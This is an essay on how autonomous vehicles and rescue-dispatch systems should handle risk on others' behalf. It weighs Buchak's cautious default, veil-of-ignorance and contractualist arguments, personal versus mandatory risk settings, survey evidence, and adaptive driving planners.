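Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, gives an example of making a risky choice for someone else. Suppose an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and it is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would greatly relieve a spasm but cause intense pain in a pulled muscle. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and slightly relieve a pulled muscle. He might reasonably choose either for himself, but Buchak thinks you should choose ice for him unless you know that he would take the risk of using heat.

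Buchak's general principle is to defer to a person's risk attitude when you know it and otherwise to use the most risk-averse attitude "within reason". That qualifier excludes, for example, the attitude of someone who gives up many good things by never leaving home for fear of a road accident. Buchak treats risk attitudes differently from tastes. It helps to know that most people like chocolate when you are buying ice cream for a stranger. But when you are taking a risk for a stranger, she thinks it doesn't matter that most people would take it, as long as a sizeable minority would not. Her principle therefore counts against a typical-judgement policy whenever the typical judgement is bold.

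Thoma suggests that designers could use this principle if they want a machine to act for its users but don't know the users' attitudes to risk. Critics question why errors of caution should be more acceptable than errors of boldness. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* points out that an overcautious financial planner deprives a client of likely gains, and that losing future income can matter as much as losing savings. Both that paper and *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* object that Buchak doesn't justify treating the two kinds of error differently.

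She does offer a justification, though. She argues that whoever chooses for you owes you an explanation if another choice would have turned out better, and that the explanation has to be stronger if you end up badly off. For someone in intense pain, "It might have been a spasm" is a poor explanation. This argument fits the shoulder case well, but it comes close to assuming that bad results have special importance, which is the claim the critics want her to defend.

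Hecht (2021), in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, argues that a bolder choice for someone else is easier to justify when that person has only bad options. This is true of each of the three people at Accident 2, because the alternative to the gamble is death.

The principle also has a more basic problem when a machine puts several people at risk. In the shoulder case, the same man gets either the relief or the pain. But if a dispatcher takes the sure rescue, the three people at Accident 2 lose their only chance of rescue rather than being protected from a gamble. Buchak's test is whether a reasonable person could reject an option as too risky, and those three have strong reason to reject the sure rescue. To get a cautious answer from her principle, the dispatcher would have to treat the four victims as one patient with a single stake in the total.

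Even then, whether the car changes lanes in the lane case depends on the formula for the risk function. With p^k, the car stays in its lane only at a setting far too cautious for rescue work. That setting is not "within reason", so under this formula the most cautious reasonable car still changes lanes.

### The choice behind a veil of ignorance

Buchak thinks that taking risks for one person is closely related to weighing the interests of many, and she defended this view again in a July lecture (Buchak 2026). She connects the two with the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment that the economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls made famous. In it, people choose rules for their society without knowing who in it they will be. Following Harsanyi, Buchak assumes they think they are equally likely to be anyone. She also gives them all the cautious attitude to risk that she treats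 as the default, and concludes that society should give extra weight to benefits for the worse off.

Buchak applies the veil of ignorance to policies whose results for each person are certain. In Thoma's cases the results are uncertain, and the veil favours the option that looks riskier. Suppose you know that you will be one of the four accident victims, but not which one. If the team goes to Accident 1, you survive only if you are the person there, so your chance is 25%. If it goes to Accident 2, you have a 75% chance of being there and then a 50% chance of rescue, so your chance of survival is 37.5%.

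| Chance of survival | Accident 1 | Accident 2 | Accident 2, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person at Accident 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Each person at Accident 2 | 0% | 50% | 34% |
| Someone equally likely to be any of the four | 25% | 37.5% | 25.5% |

The lane case puts three people at risk. If you are equally likely to be any of them, staying in lane gives you a one-third chance of facing the pedestrian's 0.3% risk. Changing lanes gives you a two-thirds chance of facing the 0.1% risk in the other car.

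| Risk of death | Stay in lane | Change lanes |
|---|---|---|
| The pedestrian | 0.3% | 0% |
| Each person in the other car | 0% | 0.1% |
| Someone equally likely to be any of the three | 0.1% | about 0.067% |

A cautious person has no reason to choose differently here, because they will either live or die. If living has a utility of 1 and dying has a utility of 0, Buchak's formula reduces to r(p), where p is the chance of survival. The risk function r never falls as p rises, so the formula never ranks a lower chance of survival above a higher one. An extreme r can at most make someone indifferent between them. A driver who would stay in lane to avoid any chance of killing two people should therefore, as a possible victim, want the car to change lanes. This argument applies even to a single emergency, because it doesn't rely on results averaging out over many.

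For a fixed group of people, each person's risk of death behind the veil of ignorance is the expected number of deaths divided by the size of the group. The veil therefore supports risk neutrality about lives, but not about every kind of harm. If one manoeuvre would certainly break your leg and another carried a small chance of killing you, there would be more than two possible results, and a cautious person might accept a worse average result to avoid the risk of death.

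The calculation also assumes that people behind the veil care only about what happens to themselves. Someone who especially dreads a disaster with no survivors could find the sure rescue attractive again. Buchak deliberately excludes concern for others at this stage because, if Alice's happiness depends on Bob's, counting her concern for him would give Bob's interests more than their fair weight.

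A critic could also object to combining uncertainty about who you will be with uncertainty about what will happen at the accident. The alternative is to value each outcome for the whole group first, and then weigh the chances of those outcomes. If we use the function 1 − √(1 − p) at both steps, the sure rescue, which saves one person in four, is worth about 0.134. Saving three in four is worth 0.5, and a 34% chance of that is worth about 0.094. The sure rescue is now worth more than the gamble in the harder version, but the gamble is still worth slightly more in the original, at about 0.146.

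*Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (Nebel, 2020) gives some reason to be wary of the combined method, but not to reject the calculation in Thoma's two cases. It argues that Buchak's veil commits her to a way of judging uncertain prospects that sometimes overrides everyone's rational preferences or guarantees a worse distribution. Neither can happen when each person simply lives or dies, as in Thoma's cases, because an option that raises everyone's chance of survival, or is certain to save more people, also raises the average chance of survival.

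### Known positions and unequal exposure

By the time a dispatcher decides, everyone knows who is at which accident. The person at Accident 1 might accept that the gamble would have been better for someone who didn't know which of these people they would be, and still ask why that matters now.

A designer can reply that the software's risk attitude is fixed long before the emergency, when nobody knows who will be involved. This ignorance is fairly realistic in traffic because people change roles. According to ERCIM News, the same person may be a pedestrian in the morning, a cyclist during the day and a passenger in an autonomous cab in the evening.

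Few people divide their time evenly between these roles, however. Suppose someone expects to be the pedestrian in a share q of lane cases and in the other car in the rest. Their risk is 0.3% × q if self-driving cars stay in lane and 0.1% × (1 − q) if they change lanes. The two risks are equal when q is one quarter. Anyone who would be the pedestrian less often than that is safer if the cars stay in lane, so a person who mostly drives could prefer this apparently cautious policy out of self-interest.

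Similarly, in the rescue case, someone who is more likely than average to have accidents alone, such as a solo motorcyclist, gains more from sure rescues of single victims. In the original version, they prefer the sure rescue once their chance of being the lone victim exceeds one third. In the 34% version, the threshold is about 25.4%, barely above the 25% assumed behind the veil.

A policy can also shift risk between whole groups. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) examines how different ways of programming self-driving cars would systematically change the kinds and degrees of risk for different groups, including people still riding in human-driven cars. Those people can't all expect to benefit from the veil's policy.

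Buchak would reply that the equal chances express the idea that everyone's interests count equally, whatever their actual exposure, and are not a forecast. That is a coherent moral position, but anyone who takes it gives up the claim that each real person would agree to the policy for their own sake. Weithman (2025) argues in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* that the equal-chance assumption is untenable.

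Rawls's complaint that utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons underlies this dispute. A patient who takes a risky treatment may lose but had a chance of gaining, whereas the person at Accident 1 has no chance of gaining anything when the rescue team drives to Accident 2.

### The strongest individual claim

Contractualists start from this complaint. They hold that a rule for living together must be justifiable to each person, so they compare people's objections one by one without adding them up. They disagree about how to do this when the results are uncertain. According to *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, those who take the ex ante view measure each person's objection by the policy's expected value for that person before anyone knows the outcome. Those who take the ex post view measure it by the harm people actually suffer.

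In *Contractualism and social risk* (2015), the philosopher Johann Frick defends the ex ante view and discusses a choice of vaccines for a million children threatened by a deadly virus. One vaccine would save every child but leave each with a paralysed leg. A second would give each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. A third would fully protect 999,000 children but certainly fail 1,000 whom the doctors can already identify. About a thousand children die with either the second or the third. But the second may be a good bet for every child, while choosing the third requires identified children to die so that others can avoid a paralysed leg. The ex ante view can therefore permit the second vaccine and reject the third.

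In the rescue case, the person at Accident 1 would lose a 100% chance of survival if the team went elsewhere, while each person at Accident 2 would lose only a 50% or 34% chance. The person at Accident 1 has the strongest individual claim, so the ex ante view favours the sure rescue. In the lane case, it favours changing lanes, because staying exposes the pedestrian to a 0.3% risk while changing exposes each person in the other car to only 0.1%. The ex ante view supports the same choice as Thoma's cautious agent in the rescue case and the same choice as the risk-neutral car in the lane case.

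Choosing the sure rescue because the person at Accident 1 has the strongest claim to help has nothing to do with caution. Suppose the team had only a 60% chance of saving that person, and a 50% chance of saving the three people at Accident 2. The person at Accident 1 would still have the strongest claim, because each of the others would have a lower chance of being saved. But a dispatcher who was cautious about the number of lives saved would normally go to Accident 2, where an almost equal chance could save three people. Someone who prefers the sure rescue in Thoma's original case may therefore be responding to one person's claim, in which case we can't infer their risk attitude from their answer.

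The ex ante view also gives different answers at different times. When the designer writes the software, people with equal exposure all have better prospects under a policy of going to Accident 2. Once the victims' positions are known, the person at Accident 1 has the strongest claim. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen criticises ex ante views for giving moral significance to irrelevant information about people's identities. Learning who is at which accident does not change how many people the team can expect to save.

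The ex post view avoids this problem but gives less guidance. Death is as bad for the pedestrian as for either person in the other car, so comparing single harms ends in a tie. The view also makes ordinary driving hard to justify, because driving will eventually kill someone, and that person's complaint is stronger than any one traveller's complaint about inconvenience if driving were banned. Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live under.

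*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* suggests discounting claims by objective risk instead of by what the decision-maker knows. This would be hard to build into a car. In the lane case, the other car has a definite speed, but the sensors have not measured it well enough to determine whether the objective risk to the people in it is close to zero or very high.

A lottery is another way to respond to competing claims. In a seminar on her cases, Thoma noted that a system could give each of the four victims the same one-in-three chance of survival by going to Accident 1 with a probability of one third and to Accident 2 otherwise. Behind the veil, this equal treatment is worse than always going to Accident 2, which gives a 37.5% chance of survival. Thoma rules out lotteries to keep the question about risk separate from the question about fairness, but real software could easily run one.

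People's claims may also differ because of what they have done. Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, imagines three students racing home from a party who jump over a wall into the path of a truck. The driver can avoid them only by steering towards a man walking on the footpath. Kauppinen thinks it would be wrong to steer towards the man, even though this would endanger fewer people, because the students' recklessness created the danger. For the same reason, he argues that designers should by default let the higher chance of harm fall on a self-driving car's user rather than on an innocent outsider.

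In the lane case the user is safe, but the other car is dangerous only if it is approaching fast. If its driver is speeding, Kauppinen's argument would weaken the driver's claim relative to the pedestrian's, but not necessarily the passenger's claim. The planner would need information about who was responsible for the danger, which a caution setting doesn't provide.

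## The argument for letting each user decide

If reasonable people disagree about how much risk a car should accept, a manufacturer could let each owner choose the car's level of caution instead of setting one level for everyone. Philosophers had earlier proposed "personal ethics settings", which would let owners choose whom their cars protect in a crash. Thoma argues that people who support these settings because of reasonable disagreement about ethics should support personal risk settings for the same reason.

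### The argument from neutrality

The main argument for a user setting relies on liberal neutrality, the principle that governments and other powerful bodies should not take sides on questions that divide reasonable people. It has four premises:

1. Reasonable people differ in their attitudes to risk.
2. Authorities, including large technology companies, should not impose one reasonable attitude on everyone.
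3. Leaving the choice to individuals avoids imposing one.
4. The risk attitude of a machine is its user's choice to make.

If all four are true, each user should set the risk attitude of their own machine. Thoma finds the argument promising but doesn't think it settles the question.

Letting each user decide works well for choices like where to have dinner. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* gives the example of Nate and Kate, who both value a popular new restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one. Each has about a 50% chance of getting a table at the new restaurant and is certain to get one at the mediocre restaurant. Nate takes the chance, and Kate chooses the certain table. Neither is making a mistake, so a booking assistant shouldn't impose Nate's risk attitude on Kate. The argument needs more defence for cars and rescue systems, because their choices affect other people.

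### Reasonable disagreement and its limits

People differ about risk. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* cites decades of experiments and observations in which most people were at least somewhat risk averse in most situations. But a common attitude can be a mistake. Defenders of expected utility theory argue that rational preferences must meet certain consistency conditions, or that people who maximise expected utility do better in the long run. Risk aversion alone doesn't violate the consistency conditions, because a person can meet them while valuing each additional gain less than the last. The long-run argument matters little to a car owner who will probably never face even one fatal dilemma.

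Some attitudes to risk are unreasonable, though. A rescue system set to save one person for certain rather than take a 99% chance of saving 100 would be too cautious on almost any view. Jason Millar, a philosopher who argues for letting users choose, accepts that some settings would be absurd. Disagreement about risk therefore supports letting users choose within a range, and somebody else has to set the limits.

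It is harder to show that authorities should stay out of the disagreement. Drivers reasonably differ about what speed is safe on a clear road, but governments set one limit for everyone, and few people think this violates neutrality. In a book reviewed by Hölzer (2025) in *Enter Technico*, Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair conclude that "we the people have to decide who to save and who to kill". In their view, disagreement about crashes is a reason for a public decision.

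A user setting isn't completely neutral either. The manufacturer still chooses the formula, the range and the default, and owners who never change the default adopt the manufacturer's attitude. A setting that is neutral among owners may also be unfair to everyone else on the road. A pedestrian can have a reasonable view about risk too, but has to live with the setting chosen by the owner of the approaching car. Thoma mentions another way to be neutral, by looking for a principle that people could accept from every reasonable point of view.

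*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that cars should have no ethics settings, whether personal or mandatory. But a car must have a risk attitude, even if it can do without rules about whom to protect, because any rule that ranks a planner's options amounts to a risk attitude.

### Whose choice it is

Millar's case for user choice starts from what he calls the tunnel problem, in which a self-driving car can either kill a child in its path or swerve into a tunnel wall and kill its passenger, Steve. He argued in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015) that Steve should decide because Steve's life is directly at risk, not the manufacturer's. Doctors explain the options and let patients choose, and Millar thinks designers should likewise explain the moral consequences of a car's settings and let users choose.

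In Robohub's *An ethical dilemma*, Millar called letting designers decide for users "paternalism by design". Paternalism means overriding people's choices for their own good, and a doctor who does this wrongs the patient. In The Conversation's *Should your robot driver kill you to save a child's life*, Millar added that people may trust cars less if designers claim this authority, and he cited a poll in support.

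The comparison with medicine doesn't account for the child. Patients decide about their own treatment, but no doctor would let a patient choose a risky operation for a stranger. In the lane case, the passenger is safe either way, so Millar's reason for consulting Steve doesn't apply. A regulator who required the car to change lanes would be protecting other people, which isn't paternalism. Thoma argues more generally that imposing a choice on someone is paternalistic only if the choice was theirs to begin with. The complaint about paternalism therefore assumes, and can't prove, that the choice belongs to the user.

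The fact that drivers have always made these choices doesn't give users the right to make them in advance. The authorities tolerate drivers' choices partly because a driver in an emergency has no time to think, and that excuse doesn't cover someone who has time to think and makes the same decision for strangers from a menu.

The user has a much better claim when nobody else is at risk. Suppose a car carrying only its adult owner is sliding on an empty, icy road. It can steer into a snowbank, which will certainly break the owner's arm, or try to regain control, which has a one-in-10,000 chance of killing the owner and will otherwise leave them unhurt. Even owners who agree on how bad each outcome would be could reasonably choose differently. If a manufacturer imposed one choice on everyone for the owners' good, Millar's complaint would be fair.

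Governments override people's attitudes to their own safety in some cases, for instance by requiring seat belts. But wearing a seat belt is almost no burden, while the owner on the icy road gives up something that matters to them whichever option they choose. If a child is in the back, the owner has a weaker claim to decide, because the child hasn't agreed to the owner's attitude.

Software could apply the owner's risk setting only when the available manoeuvres differ in their risk to the owner and to no one else. A planner like the one Geisslinger and colleagues built could detect these cases, because it calculates the risk to each road user separately.

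Using the setting more widely would shift danger onto other people. Suppose the owner's setting weights a bad result by the square root of its probability, as one of the earlier formulas does. A 0.01% chance of the owner's death would then count as 1%. If the car compared this with the unweighted probability of killing a pedestrian, it would accept almost a 1% chance of killing the pedestrian to remove the owner's 0.01% risk. The car would be treating the owner's life as worth far more than the pedestrian's, even though the owner asked only for caution.

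In rescue work, the dispatcher who uses the system bears none of the risk. The local authority that runs the service has a better claim to set the system's risk attitude, because it answers to residents who may need rescuing. But it would be choosing on their behalf, so the argument about individual freedom doesn't support its claim.

### The ethical knob

The best-known design for user choice is a dial with three positions, which Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) proposed in *The Ethical Knob*. In the altruistic position, the car sacrifices its passengers to save others. In the impartial position, it counts everyone equally and minimises deaths. In the egoistic position, it protects its passengers at other people's expense.

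They also described a continuous version for uncertain cases. The passenger's life gets a weight between 0 and 1, and a third party's life gets the remainder. The car multiplies each weight by the probability of that person's death and chooses the manoeuvre with the lower result. Suppose swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger and going straight has a 70% chance of killing a pedestrian. With the passenger's weight at 0.6, swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and going straight scores 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. The car goes straight, although an impartial car would swerve.

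The knob has a legal purpose. A driver who kills someone to save their own life may have a defence of necessity, which excuses people who act under a serious threat they did not create. A programmer who makes the same choice for the car is in no danger, so courts may not accept the defence. Contissa and colleagues suggest that the defence could apply if the user at risk made the choice. The user might still have to pay compensation, and settings that favour the user would probably raise insurance premiums.

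The law would also need to limit how selfish a setting users could choose. At a passenger weight of 0.95, the car would take an action certain to kill a pedestrian to avoid a 10% risk to its passenger. Contissa and colleagues doubt that this would be legal, and think a manufacturer that allowed an illegal setting would share the liability.

All these settings change the car's partiality but not its risk attitude. In the lane case, the car changes lanes at every setting that gives third parties any weight, so an owner who wants it to stay in its lane has no setting to choose. The designer would have to add a separate control for risk attitude, perhaps one that changed the risk function. But the necessity defence wouldn't cover an owner's choice in the lane case, because the owner is not in danger.

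### Responsibility and closeness to the harm

Thoma argues that it is unfair to blame owners for choices by their cars that they would have rejected. This point can also support letting each user set the risk attitude. If only owners can be held responsible for what their cars do, fairness requires that the cars choose as their owners would.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that only the user can be held responsible for the car, since laws differ on this. Thoma notes that German law holds individual users liable for damage caused by parking-distance systems, while in Britain a registered organisation becomes responsible for how an authorised self-driving car drives. If the organisation is responsible, the same appeal to fairness supports choosing from the organisation's point of view.

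In *‘That’s just weird’*, Milford, Elger and Shaw (2025) interviewed 46 experts who develop, deploy or regulate self-driving cars. The experts thought humans would ultimately be responsible for how the cars behave in collisions, which leaves open whether the owner or the manufacturer should answer for a particular death.

The argument from responsibility can also be circular. Contissa and colleagues would make users responsible because they had set the knob, so a supporter of user settings can't defend the knob by pointing out that users are responsible. The argument works only if owners would be liable even without a setting, and even then a legislature could change who is liable instead.

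Even if someone else is legally to blame, owners may feel responsible because they are close to the harm. Thoma thinks this is a considerable burden for people who had no control over the choice. But she allows that it would help if owners knew the designers had tried to follow the owners' considered judgement, which designers could do without offering a setting. A setting might even make the burden worse, since an owner who had chosen a bold setting could regret that choice after a death.

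### The case for a mandatory setting

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that a mandatory ethics setting is in everyone's own interest. They thought personal settings would create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by choosing selfishly, whatever the others do, but everyone ends up worse off than if all had cooperated.

*Autonomous cars* (Pan, 2022) gives an example of three people in two cars, each equally likely to be in any of the places. The people in one car must die, and each car is equally likely to be the one that decides which. If both cars are selfish, the deciding car saves its own occupants, so the victims are equally likely to be the pair or the person travelling alone, an average of 1.5 deaths. If both cars minimise deaths, only the person travelling alone dies. A shared rule of minimising deaths therefore cuts each person's chance of death from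 one half to one third.

The example can also show why people might not follow the rule voluntarily. Suppose you choose the setting for whichever car you are in. If your car is selfish and the other car minimises deaths, you die only when the other car decides and you are alone, which has a probability of 1/2 × 1/3, or about 17%. The other combinations work out in the same way:

| Your chance of death | The other car minimises deaths | The other car is selfish |
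|---|---|---|
| Your car minimises deaths | 33% | 67% |
| Your car is selfish | 17% | 50% |

A selfish setting makes you safer whatever setting others choose. But if everyone chooses it, everyone faces a 50% risk instead of 33%. Each person therefore has a reason to accept a rule that binds everyone, even though each would prefer to be exempt.

Thoma accepts that owners can gain from common rules in cases like this. She adds that mandatory fuel-efficient driving could limit emissions, and that a coordinated driving style could prevent traffic jams. But neither of her two cases is like that. When your car meets the stumbling pedestrian, the possible results and their probabilities don't depend on how other owners have set their cars. A mandatory risk-neutral policy would only make your car change lanes when you wanted it to stay. Cautious owners would get nothing in return, so Thoma concludes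 that they would not endorse the policy.

That is true if owners care only about what their own cars do. But they also walk beside roads and ride in other people's cars. Someone equally likely to be any of the three people at risk in the lane case is safer if the self-driving car changes lanes. An owner might therefore want other people's cars to change lanes while their own stays in its lane. If enough owners felt this way, they could all prefer a mandatory policy to a free choice.

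Even so, the lane case is not a prisoner's dilemma. Owners are no safer when their own cars stay in lane, so they have no selfish reason to resist a mandatory policy. The policy would require them to give up a moral preference about their own cars for a small gain in safety elsewhere. Some cautious owners would accept this trade, and others could reasonably refuse.

*Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* raises the further objection that owners given free choice would program their cars to save their own families or people like themselves. Although each owner would still decide what risks to take with strangers' lives, a manufacturer could prevent this favoritism by offering a setting for caution about the number of deaths, with no control over who dies.

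### What people say they want

Gogoll and Müller assume that people would choose selfish settings. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reported early evidence for this from six online surveys of 1,928 Americans. In the first survey, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another survey, only 23% of 451 participants approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

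Participants were less willing to buy a car that minimised casualties than to praise it. When 259 people imagined riding with a family member, their median likelihood of buying one was 19 on a 100-point scale, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers. Another 267 people divided 100 points among several algorithms. They gave the algorithm that sacrificed the passenger to save ten people a median of 50 points when judging which was most moral, and 50 when choosing for other people's cars, but only 33 when choosing which to buy.

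The last two surveys asked about regulation. Among 376 people, average support for legally enforcing the sacrifice stayed below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario. Among 393 others, the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that a mandate could cost lives by delaying the adoption of safer cars. They also cautioned that these attitudes, recorded when the public issue was just emerging, might not last.

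Later evidence suggests that buyers may be less selfish. Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues surveyed 186 people in the UK and 346 in Japan for *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* (2022). They offered a choice of cars that would always save the pedestrians, the occupants or the greater number. Only 23.4% of the British participants and 15.6% of the Japanese chose the car that saved its occupants. But those figures rose to 57% and 40.2% when participants imagined a young family member often riding in the car.

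The survey also measured willingness to buy, first without mentioning any crash algorithm and then on the assumption that every car had the same one:

| Share likely to buy a driverless car | UK | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm mentioned | 74% | 82% |
| All cars save their occupants | 47% | not compared here |
| All cars save pedestrians | not compared here | 60% |
| Likely to buy under at least one of the three mandates | 76.9% | 78.9% |
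| Likely to buy under every mandate | 11.8% | 13.6% |

Takaguchi and colleagues conclude that personal settings would lead more people to buy driverless cars. If the cars prevent most crashes, their wider use could save more lives than a mandate to minimise deaths in the remaining crashes. They suggest that governments could allow personal settings at first and introduce a mandate once driverless cars have replaced most other cars.

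This argument is based on results, so it doesn't depend on users having a right to choose. But the survey had no question about how likely people were to buy a car with a personal setting. The drop from 74% or 82% may have occurred partly because the later questions made people think about fatal crashes. The share who would buy under at least one mandate is better evidence, because it suggests most people could find an algorithm they liked. Even those people were imagining that every other car used the same algorithm, which would not be true if owners chose for themselves. The argument also matters less for robotaxis, whose passengers are not buying a car.

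Participants in both surveys said whom a car should save when the outcomes were certain. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) studied ordinary traffic, where a car's position on the road shifts risk from one person to another. A representative sample of Germans saw interactive pictures of traffic situations and said how the car should drive. They were willing to take risks themselves to benefit other road users. An earlier version of the study, by Krügel, suggested that moral views and self-interest may conflict less when people face risks instead of certain deaths. If so, there is less reason to force owners to be unselfish.

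The newest of these surveys suggests that buyers may not care much about crash algorithms. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice*, asked 1,032 South Koreans to choose between cars that differed in price, accident probability, liability, whether the algorithm was personalised, and whether the car protected its driver or pedestrians. Whom the car protected had no significant effect on people's choices. They were much more willing to accept a car if it had a lower chance of an accident, or if the manufacturer or software developer was liable instead of the driver. A personal setting that made owners responsible for its results, as the ethical knob would, could therefore deter the buyers it was meant to attract.

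## User settings in practice and the limits regulators set

A car can follow its owner's attitude to risk only if someone first measures it. The owner could choose between bets on a screen, describe their habits, or let the car learn from how they drive. Researchers have tried all three methods, and the results often differ.

### Measuring one person's attitude

The best-known test is a ten-row price list that the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury published in 2002. In each row, the person chooses between two bets. Option A pays $2.00 or $1.60, so little depends on luck. Option B pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of winning the larger prize is the same for both options, and it rises from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last.

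| Row | Chance of the larger prize | Average payout of A | Average payout of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $1.64 | $0.48 |
| 4 | 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 |
| 5 | 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 |
| 6 | 60% | $1.84 | $2.35 |
| 7 | 70% | $1.88 | $2.73 |
| 10 | 100% | $2.00 | $3.85 |

A risk-neutral person chooses A in the first four rows and B from the fifth. Someone who stays with A for longer gives up money on average for a more certain result, and the later they switch, the more they are willing to give up. According to *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, between 56% and 81% of Holt and Laury's participants were risk averse, depending on the experimental conditions. Between 13% and 29% were risk neutral, and the rest preferred risk.

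Holt and Laury also found that people were more cautious when the money was real than when it was imaginary. Larger prizes made them more cautious still, but only if the prizes were real. Holt and Laury concluded that people can't imagine how they would behave when a lot is at stake, and that they usually underestimate how far they would go to avoid risk. An owner who sets up a car by answering hypothetical questions may therefore get a car that takes more risk than they would want on the road.

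A much simpler method is to ask people how willing they are to take risks, on a scale from 0 to 10. Thomas Dohmen and colleagues did this in a representative survey of about 22,000 Germans, and the answers were a fairly reliable guide to people's general attitude to risk. Details such as reported traffic offences, smoking and choice of job also predicted people's attitudes and their choices in experiments with real money.

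Observing what people do avoids the distortions that poor memory and the wish to look good can introduce when people describe themselves. An investment app, for example, has a complete record of its user's trades, but the record doesn't show which other options the user noticed or whether they were happy with the result. An AI system could easily infer a preference from a comparison the user never made.

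Different tests also give different answers for the same person. People are much more cautious when selling a lottery ticket than when buying one, and they choose differently when picking between two bets than when naming a price for each. In a 2014 review, Holt and Laury found it troubling that different tests also rank the same people's caution differently. A manufacturer could correct a test that made everybody look too cautious by the same amount, but not one that ranked owners in the wrong order.

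*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* therefore advises developers not to rely on hypothetical bets. It suggests starting with the 0-to-10 question, placing each user in one of five broad classes, and then adjusting based on their behaviour within a single area of life. For international flights, the most cautious class would arrive at the airport six hours early and the boldest class one hour early. This approach seems sensible for airports, because people take many flights and can say afterwards whether the wait was too long.

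Drivers get no such feedback on fatal dilemmas. Hardly any driver has a record of choices like the one in the lane case, and no one can run an experiment with real deaths. The only direct evidence is hypothetical choices, which predict real behaviour poorly.

### From money to strangers' lives

Dohmen's group also asked about risk-taking in particular areas, including money, health and driving. People who took more risks in one area tended to take more in the others, with correlations of about 0.5. A single underlying trait could account for about 60% of the variation between people. But at that correlation, answers about money explain only about a quarter of the variation in answers about driving, so even a perfect measure of how an owner invests would be only a rough guide to how they want their car to drive.

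A car could copy its owner's driving to match their attitude to risk, but it would also copy behaviour that has other causes. A driver who follows the car in front too closely may accept the danger, enjoy it, be late for work, or not realise how long the car takes to stop. Only accepting the danger is an attitude to risk, and there is no reason for a car that estimates its stopping distance accurately to copy a driver's misjudgement of it. Some owners may also want the car to drive better than they do.

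The choice of formula can introduce another error. Suppose an owner values every dollar equally and chooses A in the first six rows of the price list and B after that. If r is the weight the owner gives the larger prize, A is worth 1.60 + 0.40r and B is worth 0.10 + 3.75r, so the two are equal when r is about 0.448. The owner's weight must therefore reach this value between a 60% and a 70% chance of the larger prize.

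With the risk function p^k, those answers put k between about 1.57 and 2.25. The car in the lane case then changes lanes, because it would stay only if k were above about 482. With the function 1 − (1 − p)^c, the same answers put c between about 0.49 and 0.65, and the car stays in its lane whenever c is below 0.63. An owner who answers every question consistently could therefore get either choice, depending on which formula the manufacturer's engineers prefer.

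All of these questions concern the owner's own money, health or safety. A person may take risks with their savings and still think it wrong to risk a pedestrian's life, or the reverse. To learn how owners would treat strangers, a manufacturer would have to ask about strangers, and the question would still be hypothetical.

### Three planners that adapt to the user

Several recent research systems learn mainly how fast and how smoothly the passenger wants to travel, which is narrower than a risk attitude. They differ in how much they let the user influence the car's safety margins. Two of them set these margins partly by time to collision, the number of seconds before two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction.

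In *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026), Mo, Wang and colleagues give the passenger no direct influence over the weight on collision risk. Their planner adds two penalties that count equally. The first is for collision risk and begins when the time to collision falls below five seconds. The second combines slowness, harsh acceleration and motion sickness, with weights the planner learns by comparing how the passenger felt on different trips. A separate safety program checks the next 1.5 seconds of each plan and replaces the command if it predicts a collision.

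The team tested the planner on a simulated three-lane highway with three invented passengers, each at three levels of susceptibility to motion sickness. Alice cares only about speed, Bob balances speed against comfort, and Zoey likes speed until she starts to feel sick. The planner learned from 256 one-minute trips for each of the nine combinations. No collisions occurred in those trips or in the 1,188 evaluation trips.

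The passengers' preferences still affected safety margins. The shortest time to collision on a trip averaged 4.1 seconds for Bob, 3.1 for Zoey and 2.6 for Alice across the three levels of susceptibility. The safety program overrode Alice's planner more than twice as often as Bob's. Each combination had only four final test trips, so the exact figures are uncertain, but Alice's margin was smaller than Bob's at every level of susceptibility.

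This can happen because the passenger's weights affect how the planner trades safety for speed. Those weights each start at one third and always add up to one. In one of Alice's cases, the weight on speed rose to 0.98, which almost tripled the penalty for going slowly while the penalty for collision risk stayed the same. The same gain in speed could then justify more collision risk, even though the weight on collisions was fixed.

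*RESPOND* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a threshold instead. Its system, which relies partly on a large language model, scores the danger from the vehicles in front and behind from 0 to 1. At 0.75 or above, it ignores the user's preferences and uses responses chosen to avoid a crash. Below 0.75, it can follow a style the user has taught it. In a training session of 20 steps, the user sees what the car proposes and can suggest something else, such as accelerating. The system stores the correction as a rule for similar situations.

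Chen and colleagues tested the system in 30-second drives on a simulated four-lane highway. Without a personal style, it averaged 16.9 metres per second and finished every drive without a collision. With a "Sporty" style, its average speed rose by 15% to 19.4 metres per second, but it finished only 80% of drives without a collision. That collision rate is hard to reconcile with their description of the result as personalisation without a critical loss of safety, even in a simulator with dense traffic.

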